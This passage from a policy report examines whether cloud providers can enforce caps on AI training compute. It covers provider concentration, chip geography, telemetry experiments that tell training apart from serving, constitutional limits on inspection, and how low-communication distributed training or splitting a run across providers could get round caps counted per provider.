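The table is incomplete. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, most of them for computing, totalled $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Much of this may never be spent. In the previous amendment, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total could be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). The big clouds' contracts are firmer than the neoclouds', so rented frontier compute may stay more concentrated than the number of announced deals suggests.

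Public records do not show the whole network either. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' own filings and found eighteen relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in only four. To identify everyone who rents compute to a developer, a regulator would have to require disclosure from both the developer and the providers, then compare their answers.

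Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also has software that assigns each job to specific chips at a specific cloud provider. Anthropic can therefore see all of its own computing, while each provider sees only the part that runs on its machines.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on companies that compete with it. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and places them in dedicated buildings run by other firms. The first of these sites opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Anthropic owns very little so far, although it is often described as building its own data centres. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not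 yet begun. OpenAI is also reportedly interested in investing in its own compute, according to Epoch AI.

A lease of this kind may make training limits harder to enforce than either cloud rental or outright ownership would. The chip-maker Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, the data-centre company Fluidstack provides development and operations services, and Anthropic decides what runs. Broadcom could refuse to sign another lease, and the firm running the building could presumably cut the power, but neither is selling computing by the hour or has an obvious reason to measure how much Anthropic does. A law would have to specify which company is the provider. Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending, so this problem is likely to matter more each year.

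All of these quantities are growing quickly. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to a machine-written brief on the amended filing, 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026). At Epoch's end-2025 conversion rate, 3.5 gigawatts is about 3 million H100e, two and a half times Anthropic's total a year earlier, and newer chips would raise that figure further. Press reports have given higher numbers, such as the 5 gigawatts for 2026 that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. The December 2025 estimates are the latest that compare all five developers on one scale, but they are a poor guide to how much compute each one has now.

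### How many companies could host a frontier run

Heim and colleagues argued that a regulator would have few providers to supervise. Whether this is right depends almost entirely on where the cap is set.

Epoch has little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025, so any count has to assume a size for today's largest runs. If that size is 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap in the proposed agreements, a 100-day run at 40% of peak speed would need about 290,000 H100s.

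Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle each own more than that and sell cloud services. Oracle is the smallest of the four, but it bought an estimated 7% to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, or several hundred thousand H100e. SpaceX had about 550,000 H100e at its two Memphis sites at the end of 2025. Meta had enough chips but did not yet rent them out.

CoreWeave probably qualifies too. It took in about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If its customers paid between $1.34 and $2 per H100e-hour, it was renting out roughly 450,000 to 680,000 H100e. Much of this compute reached the final user through another company. Epoch believes CoreWeave's largest customer, with 45% of its revenue, was Microsoft.

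Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 4.2 million went to buyers other than the five hyperscalers, SpaceX and the Chinese companies. These buyers include CoreWeave, other neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses. At most 14 of them could have had the 290,000 H100e needed for a run of this size, and the chips are in fact spread among far more owners. Elon Musk spoke in October 2026 of "200+ neoclouds", many of which he expected to fail or merge. A fair estimate is that six to nine companies outside China could sell the compute for such a run.

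The ceiling rises tenfold each time the cap falls tenfold:

| Size of 100-day run | H100s needed | Most owners that could have enough, outside the hyperscalers, SpaceX and China |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 14 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 140 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,400 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 14,000 |

The ceilings in the right-hand column are far above the true numbers, since they assume that nobody owns more than the minimum, but they do show how the regulator's job changes with the cap. At 10^27 FLOP, the regulator could know every provider personally. At 10^24, the strictest proposed cap, almost any neocloud could host a run over the limit, and so could many companies and universities that rent to nobody. The ceilings also rise as world AI compute grows, even if the cap stays the same. Compute roughly tripled in 2025, and another such year would raise the first ceiling from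 14 to about 40.

In China, all companies together owned about 1 million H100e, so at most three could have had 290,000 each. The country's large cloud sellers are Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of computing power there when measured by rated speed, which may not match performance in real use. A cap that only the United States and its allies adopted would not cover these companies. Under an international agreement, the Chinese government would have a small, easily listed group to supervise.

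A provider may own enough chips for a large training run and still be unable to host it. A conventional training run needs chips that are close together, and few sites held 290,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Amazon's Indiana campus and Colossus 1 did, and Anthropic now occupies both. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that few chips were idle. A developer that lost its provider would find it hard to replace such a large cluster quickly, though a rich one might still manage it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its long-term deals.

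### Where the rentable chips are

A cloud provider can keep machines outside its home country, and a government can most easily inspect or shut down those on its own soil. The best public map of where they are is a census by the Oxford Internet Institute. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) lists every "region", a group of connected data centres that a customer can choose, offered by six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. It also records which Nvidia chips each region offered, based on the companies' websites and customer interfaces in October 2023.

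Researchers counted 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered any of the AI chips on their list. Most countries had no cloud region of any kind.

| Regions offering | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| any listed AI chip | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| V100 (2017) | 17 | 19 | 45 |
| A100 (2020) | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| H100 (the newest in 2023) | 8 | 0 | 1 |

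China had slightly more regions than the United States, but eight of the nine regions with H100s, the chips that mattered most for training, were in the United States. The ninth was in the Netherlands. American export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why nearly every other country lacked them too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips reach American data centres first and other countries later.

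If that pattern still held, the United States could enforce a cap on most rented frontier training without asking another government for help, while a country such as Brazil or Poland would have almost nothing to enforce it on. But the census is three years old and was taken during the H100's first year on sale, when the chip had had little time to spread. It also leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds, Google's TPUs and all private clusters, which together make up a large part of frontier compute by Epoch's later figures, including all of SpaceX's and most of Google's.

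The census also doesn't count chips, so a region with a few dozen H100s appears the same as one with 50,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to fill this gap by interviewing ten experts, three of them at hyperscale cloud companies. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, but none would or could give a number, because cloud companies treat the distribution of their chips as highly confidential. A regulator enforcing a cap would need a legal right to that information for each site.

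## Can a provider tell that a customer is training a large model?

A provider usually can, if the customer isn't hiding anything. In experiments published in 2026, researchers distinguished training from other uses of AI chips about 97% or 98% of the time without looking at any code or data. But they measured only one to eight chips at a time, while a training run near a high cap would use tens of thousands. And because nearly every customer is innocent, even a test with 98% accuracy could flag more innocent customers than guilty ones.

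Most of these researchers were thinking of a general training limit or a treaty. The legal arguments came largely from a US proposal aimed at foreign customers.

### What a provider sees from outside

The table draws mainly on a survey of providers' data by Heim and colleagues.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done |
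| Power draw | Yes, for maintenance | How hard the machines are working, and in what rhythm |
| Traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines are working on the same job |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Yes, sometimes for billing | Whether the job is answering outside users |
| Storage used | Yes | Roughly how much data the customer keeps |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | What kind of calculation is running |
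| Code, training data and settings | No | What the job actually is |

Encryption can prevent a provider from reading a customer's data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers hold their own encryption keys, so the companies store files they can't read, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. All three also sell *confidential computing*, in which the hardware hides a customer's data from the cloud company even while the chips are processing it. The provider can still see how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Confidential computing can slow the training of large models substantially, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which gives developers a reason to avoid it for their biggest jobs.

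Readings from inside a chip are also only as trustworthy as the software that collects them. On a shared machine the provider runs that software, but a customer who rents whole machines may run its own. A meter on the power cable doesn't depend on the customer's software. Network switches are another possible source of readings. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building safeguards into the hardware so that a regulator can be more confident that the readings came from the chips in question.

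### A procedure for classifying jobs

Heim and colleagues divide AI work into trying out designs, training a model, refining it afterwards, and running it for users. They propose that a provider sort its customers' jobs as follows:

1. The provider lists the combinations of chips and networking it sells that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Most providers specialise in a few types of hardware, so the list should be short.
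2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each combination and records their power use, traffic and chip activity. Providers with similar hardware could pool these recordings.
3. From the recordings, it writes simple rules or trains a statistical classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs from labelled examples.
4. When a customer asks for hardware on the list, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the job is.
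5. Once the job is running, the provider applies the classifier, compares the result with the customer's declaration, and investigates further if the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

In 2024, the team expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular traffic patterns between machines, and exchange little data with the internet.

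The hard part of building a classifier to detect large training runs is getting recordings of them. No provider will carry out a few dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP, at more than $100 million each, just to train a classifier. The classifier would have to extrapolate from smaller runs or learn from the few customers who train at that scale. Heim and colleagues also warn that academic tests use tidier software and fewer kinds of hardware than a working cloud, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

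### What the experiments found

Training leaves a physical trace because it involves more than running a model. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each training step into a forward pass, in which the model processes its input; a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each of the model's numbers; and an update, which makes the adjustments. Serving, or running a finished model for users, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much as running the model on it.

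In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster and tried to identify which of 26 neural-network designs each job used. Their best method identified the design correctly 93% of the time from one minute of seven readings per chip, including power, temperature and memory use. On the first minute of a job, no method did better than about 83%, perhaps because loading data looks much the same whatever the model. Every job in the collection was a training job, so the test couldn't show whether a provider can distinguish training from serving a trained model.

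*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) did test that. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would need such a method. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip two generations newer than the A100. The jobs comprised 867 training runs, 352 runs of finished models, and 185 other tasks such as video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation. The researchers recorded nine readings every second, all of which the chips can report without slowing down.

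The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. When trained on eight of the chip models, it classified undisguised jobs on the ninth with more than 99% accuracy, so a provider might not have to build a new classifier for every generation of chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe that the customer's software cannot influence around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier was 97% accurate on AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power use during each update, when the chip mostly moves data instead of calculating. The researchers had arranged the jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A provider can't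 arrange its customers' jobs this way, but it can record for longer than five seconds.

A data centre may have only one power meter for thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeated power drops of a large training run in readings at that scale. The chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, and power drops by around 30% during each pause. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of openly conducted training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

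These results come from a simulation. Real measurements of whole data centres are proprietary, so the team had to invent a model of how serving uses power. Serving can have a rhythm too, for example when a company runs a large batch of questions through a model overnight, so the real false-alarm rate could be well above 1%. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter is also a poor guide to the amount of computation.

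A monitor can be built to recognize the customer's declared work and flag everything else, rather than to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training, but only 0.6% of ordinary text generation and 0.1% of idle time. This approach fits well with the customer declarations that Heim and colleagues propose. But the reference recordings have to be complete. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor flagged nearly all of it. A cloud customer that changed its software every week would presumably need new recordings just as often.

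Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is good for a single chip. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each had a separate monitor with that rate, the provider would receive over 1,100 false alarms an hour. The provider would have to combine the chips' readings before acting on them, which Kimpson did not test.

In most of these experiments, accuracy fell when the researchers disguised the job.

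The jump from eight chips to 20,000 may partly help the provider. Chips in a large run work in step, so their rhythms add up, while those of unrelated jobs tend to blur together. For this reason, Kimpson and colleagues regard a single chip as the hardest case. A large run also produces heavy traffic between machines, which a small experiment can't reproduce. But this argument rests on physics, and the errors that matter most to a provider will come from unusual but lawful customers whose jobs no researcher thought to test.

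### Training that looks like serving

Reinforcement learning has made training harder to distinguish from serving. In this method, a model writes many answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. While the model is writing, the chips do the same work as when the model answers paying users. The training runs described in the 2026 experiments are ordinary training and fine-tuning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to reinforcement learning.

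Rough arithmetic shows how much of a run this could affect. Suppose the model writes each word once and trains on it once. By the ratio above, training takes three times as much computation as writing. But writing uses chips less efficiently, because the model produces one word after another. If writing is a tenth as efficient as training (a figure chosen only for illustration), it takes up 10 of every 13 chip-hours, and a correct classifier would label about three-quarters of the chip time as serving.

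This also makes it harder for the provider to estimate the run's size. In the same example, a provider would overestimate the total computation about threefold if it assumed normal training efficiency throughout, and underestimate it by a quarter if it left out everything that resembled serving. Whoever writes the cap would have to decide whether the computation used to generate text counts towards it, and the provider would need a way to tell which text a developer used for training.

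Internet traffic can help a provider tell training from serving, because answers for paying users have to leave the data centre, while those generated during training can stay inside. But low outbound traffic doesn't prove that a customer is training a model, since companies also run models internally to test them or to process their own documents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and serving may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as the two converge.

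### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose that providers run 100,000 large jobs in a year and that 20 of them break the cap. Suppose also that a test catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful jobs. The test would catch 19 of the 20 violations but also flag about 1,000 lawful jobs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. At the 3.1% false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would wrongly flag about 3,100 jobs.

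Before running a classifier, a provider can remove most of these by using billing records to rule out customers whose chips could not have reached the cap even at full speed. The table assumes that all 20 violators remain after this step.

| Jobs left to test | False-alarm rate | Violators caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
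| 5,000 | 1% | 19 | 50 | 28% |
| 200 | 1% | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| 200 | 10% | 19 | 18 | 51% |

The last line is probably more realistic than the one above it. Customers who rent 20,000 connected chips are often training something, and most of them will be within the law. A perfect detector of training would flag everyone who is training, including the lawful customers. None of the experiments tested whether a provider can tell that one model used more than the permitted amount of compute, which is what the provider needs to know. Even so, 37 alarms a year are few enough for engineers to investigate by talking to the customers.

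The number of jobs left to test depends on the cap. At 10^24 FLOP, which many more customers can afford, there might be thousands. The first step also fails if a customer splits a run among several providers.

Repeated testing increases the number of false alarms. A provider that tested a month-long job every five minutes would run 8,640 tests. With a 1% error rate per test, an innocent customer would set off about 86 alarms. Kimpson and colleagues instead accumulate evidence over many readings and raise an alarm only when the total becomes very unlikely for a data centre without a large training run. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, their method raised three false alarms. Longer observation reduces errors caused by random noise, but if a customer's lawful work resembles training, it makes the provider more confident in the wrong conclusion.

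Providers and regulators would also choose different settings for the same test. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for hidden training would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, while a cloud company would rather not accuse its customers. If the law lets providers choose the setting, they will probably choose a lenient one.

### Legal limits on inspection

To resolve an uncertain alarm, a provider would want to look at the customer's code or data. Lu argues that a US law requiring providers to do so could conflict with the Constitution.

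The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It also applies to a private company acting mainly on the government's behalf, but not to one that inspects its own systems for its own reasons. Lu draws a comparison with federal law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online companies to report such material when they find it but not to look for it. Several appeals courts have ruled that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. A law that ordered cloud companies to examine training data would be much harder to defend, because these companies have built their services not to see that data.

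Courts would also ask whether the customer could reasonably expect privacy. Lu thinks that encrypting data supports that expectation, much as locking a briefcase does. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which has never given a text constitutional protection. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. A provider's contracts could require customers to consent to inspection, although courts disagree about how much privacy people give up by accepting terms of service. Consent seems more convincing from a developer whose lawyers negotiated a $100 million contract than from someone who clicked "agree" on a website.

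Records of use have much weaker protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are not private, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of computing a customer buys the same way.

Detailed power recordings can reveal more than billing records do. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the design of AI models and even users' text. A court might not treat readings taken millions of times a second as ordinary billing records. Less frequent readings from a meter for the whole building would be easier to defend and might be enough to detect a large training run.

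The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say, but courts generally let the government require businesses to report plain facts if doing so isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks the time and size of a training run would qualify. A 2024 draft US rule would have required cloud companies to give a judgement about whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and that might not qualify. By the same reasoning, a provider should report its measurements and not present a classifier's guess as fact.

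Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would be compelled speech. This is less certain, since some scholars consider such software purely functional and therefore not speech. The best-known test case ended without a ruling in 2016, when the FBI stopped trying to make Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone because it had found another way to get into it.

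Lu would restrict government demands to objective totals, such as chips and hours, which providers already have. Regulators could use these totals to clear every customer who could not have reached the cap, but not to learn what the largest customers did with their chips. Lu concedes that giving regulators less information makes the scheme less useful.

Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could eventually let those customers prove what they ran without revealing their code or data, since the hardware can certify selected facts about a job. Chips such as the H100 already have the necessary features. But when they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully proved the method in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on certifying training than on checking finished models.

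## Training one model at several sites, and caps counted per provider

A provider that perfectly measures its own customers' computing use can still miss a training run over the limit, because a customer may be doing the rest of the work elsewhere. Distance used to make this hard, but since 2023 researchers have published training methods that need hundreds of times less communication between sites, and start-ups have used such methods to train models over the internet. The largest of these runs took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much as the largest models of 2025. A rich developer renting from ten cloud companies would face fewer obstacles than the start-ups did, so it could probably train a larger model this way.

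This evidence matters more for a general training limit than for export controls, which bar certain customers from advanced chips whatever the size of the job.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

To speed up training, a developer gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. At every step, each group calculates how to adjust each of the model's numbers, called parameters. The groups then average their adjustments and all apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. No group can begin the next step until it has the average.

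With a model of 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, each site sends 200 gigabytes per exchange. If the sites exchange at every step and a step takes ten seconds, each has to send 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, every second. If they exchange only at every hundredth step, they have 1,000 seconds to send the same 200 gigabytes, and 1.6 gigabits a second is enough. The table gives the speed each site needs in one direction, again with ten-second steps. The larger model in the table is the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B.

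| Sites exchange | 100 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| at every step | 160 gigabits a second | 650 gigabits a second |
| at every 100th step | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| at every 500th step | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training of a large model is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, a single update would take about eight days at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

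### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that the sites can work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". They adapted the method from federated learning, in which many separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own part of the training text.
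2. Each site trains its copy alone, in the usual way, for several hundred steps. These are the local or "inner" steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new copy from the one it started with, which gives one number per parameter for the total change.
4. The sites send these changes out and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared copy. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called Nesterov momentum.
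6. Every site receives the updated copy, and the next round begins.

If θ is the shared copy and θᵢ is site i's copy after its local steps, the average change across k sites is Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ). Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the sites' models. The team also tried this, and it worked worse than the version with momentum.

The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips that exchanged changes to the model every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. Ordinary training reached 14.72 with eight times as many steps, but took eight times as long. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards.

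The original DiLoCo cuts the total data sent but not the peak rate, because all the sites stop and exchange everything at once. With 1.6-gigabit lines, the sites in the example above would train for 1,000 seconds and then wait another 1,000. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes most of the waiting. The sites divide the model into fragments and send them one at a time while training continues. They also shrink each number they send to four bits. According to Epoch AI, the combination needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training.

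Training this way lowers the model's quality. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. The most useful measurements come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which derives scaling laws for DiLoCo, meaning formulas for how its results change with size. Epoch AI calculates from them that going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern held up to 10,000 sites, matching the quality of a model trained at a single site would take about six times the compute.

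### What researchers have trained this way

Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 at up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took about eight minutes to exchange updates. The finished model was weak, answering 32.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Llama 2 7B, a smaller Meta model trained on twice as much text, got 41.7%.

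Nous Research, another start-up, uses a different method to train its Consilience model. The sites exchange updates at every training step, but each sends only the most important changes and saves the rest for later. The version from the first training run scored 24.2% on the same exam, no better than guessing.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the run, and at least 70 participants did over its course, with up to 20 contributing to each round. They exchanged changes to the model every 30 steps, sending only one number in 64, compressed to two bits. The chips trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging, so they were calculating about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of similar size from 2023, but did slightly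 worse on some other tests. The paper notes that the models also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

They describe the connections as ordinary internet links, with at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Their other figures fit megabytes better. Their compression ratio implies that each participant's update is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 17 of these would take 68 seconds at 500 megabytes a second, but nine minutes at 500 megabits. If the speeds are in megabytes, the participants had download speeds of around four gigabits a second, which businesses can buy but few homes have.

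Google has worked on the same problem with far better equipment. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets each site run at its own pace, while a central program collects whatever updates have arrived without waiting for the slowest site. With eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also worked with two generations of chip in one run, and it seems to lose less quality as models grow. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

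Compute figures below without a cited source use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

| Run | Parameters | Groups of chips | Compute | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, main test (2023) | 150 million | 8 | very small | slightly better than ordinary training |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | below a smaller Meta model |
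| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | varied | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | no better than guessing on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | close to Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, largest comparison (2026) | 9 billion | 8 | 8 × 10^21 FLOP | equal to ordinary training |

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites than the training described above. The machines that generate answers need only a fairly recent copy of the model and don't have to stay synchronized with one another. Prime Intellect used more than 800 of them to refine an existing 32-billion-parameter model into INTELLECT-2. Together they had four times the compute of the machines doing the training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though they aren't sure that dividing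 the work was the cause. Prime Intellect returned to training in one place for its successor, INTELLECT-3. A provider would still have trouble recognizing a divided run, since most of the work resembles serving a finished model.

### How far this is from the frontier

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That was about 1,000 times less compute than was used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, falls within the same range. It used about half the compute allowed by the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, and about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

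The compute used in internet training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers and start-ups would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, simulates proteins and could in theory have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so this figure is only a rough guide. They also estimate that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. At April 2026 rental prices, that would barely pay for one run of 10^26 FLOP.

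A developer trying to evade a cap would not need volunteers. Kryś and colleagues distinguish *decentralised* training, in which a community contributes chips and nobody is in charge, from *distributed* training, in which one company coordinates several sites. Frontier developers already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, as Google did Gemini 1.5, although neither company has said how far apart its sites were.

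Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to split training across several sites, because it makes electricity easier to get. Five gigawatts are hard to supply in one place and easier to spread over several counties or states, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt run at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. So a regulator can't treat training at several sites as a sign of evasion.

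Nobody has published a low-communication run anywhere near 10^26 FLOP, and the loss of quality at that size is unknown. But a company with a few large sites and good fibre would train under conditions much closer to Google's tests than to Covenant's.

### Dividing a run of 10^26 FLOP

If the law let each customer use up to 10^25 FLOP at each provider, and nobody added up the totals, a developer could train a 10^26 FLOP model by splitting the work among a little over ten providers. Researchers call this *compute structuring*, after the practice of breaking a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

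The developer could use the providers one after another. It would rent 29,000 H100s from one provider for about nine days, save a copy of the partly trained model, and continue training with the next provider. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider this the most straightforward method because it changes only the logistics and needs no new algorithm. But few providers have that many connected chips available, and fewer would want to rent them out for nine days.

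With DiLoCo or a similar method, the developer could instead rent about 2,600 H100s from each of 11 providers for 100 days. Far more companies could supply these smaller clusters. But training this way lowers the model's quality, and the developer has to make up for that with extra compute and therefore extra contracts. The next table extrapolates Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from eight sites to larger numbers of sites, so its lower rows are very rough.

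| Most compute allowed per contract | Contracts if division cost nothing | Contracts with the loss of quality | Total compute needed | H100s per contract, for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 11 | about 18 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2,900 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 101 | about 300 | 3 × 10^26 | 290 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,001 | about 5,300 | 5 × 10^26 | 29 |

A developer could split a run across eighteen contracts without great difficulty. The contracts would cost roughly $200 million to $840 million in total, compared with $115 million to $480 million for an undivided run. The number of suppliers would not look odd either, since Anthropic has large commitments to at least seven. Three hundred contracts would be much harder, because the developer would have to negotiate, connect and pay for all of them without anyone noticing. A low limit per contract therefore gives some protection even if nobody adds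 up the totals, but it also catches many more innocent customers.

The table also shows why Heim and colleagues are only partly right that splitting a run would take more than ten *large* providers. Each provider needs only enough chips for its own part of the run, and the maximum number of companies that could have enough is ten times higher for a part of 10^25 FLOP than for the full 10^26 FLOP.

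### Rules that add the parts together

The simplest fix for caps counted per provider is to keep one running total for each beneficial owner across all providers. If the law also counts computing done on the owner's own chips, a developer can't keep part of a training run out of the total by doing it in its own building. But a customer that hides its ownership behind front companies gets a new allowance for each one.

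Someone also has to add up each customer's compute across providers. In the most detailed plan, by Seferis and Fist, providers report large jobs to a regulator, identifying each customer by a code instead of a name. Providers first sort jobs by total compute, speed, and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest setting the compute threshold for sorting at 10^24 FLOP, so that the sorting catches the parts of a divided run.

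For each customer, the regulator then adds together

- jobs that follow one another,
- jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and
- combinations of the two.

An inspector looks more closely if the total passes the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Seferis and Fist would rather have too many inspections than miss a run. They add that a customer can disguise a job only by running extra activity alongside it, since the training still needs the same compute.

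That reasoning is sound for jobs run one after another, because the regulator doesn't need to know how they are connected, but it is weaker for jobs run at the same time. The plan is also theoretical, and nobody has tried it on real customers' jobs.

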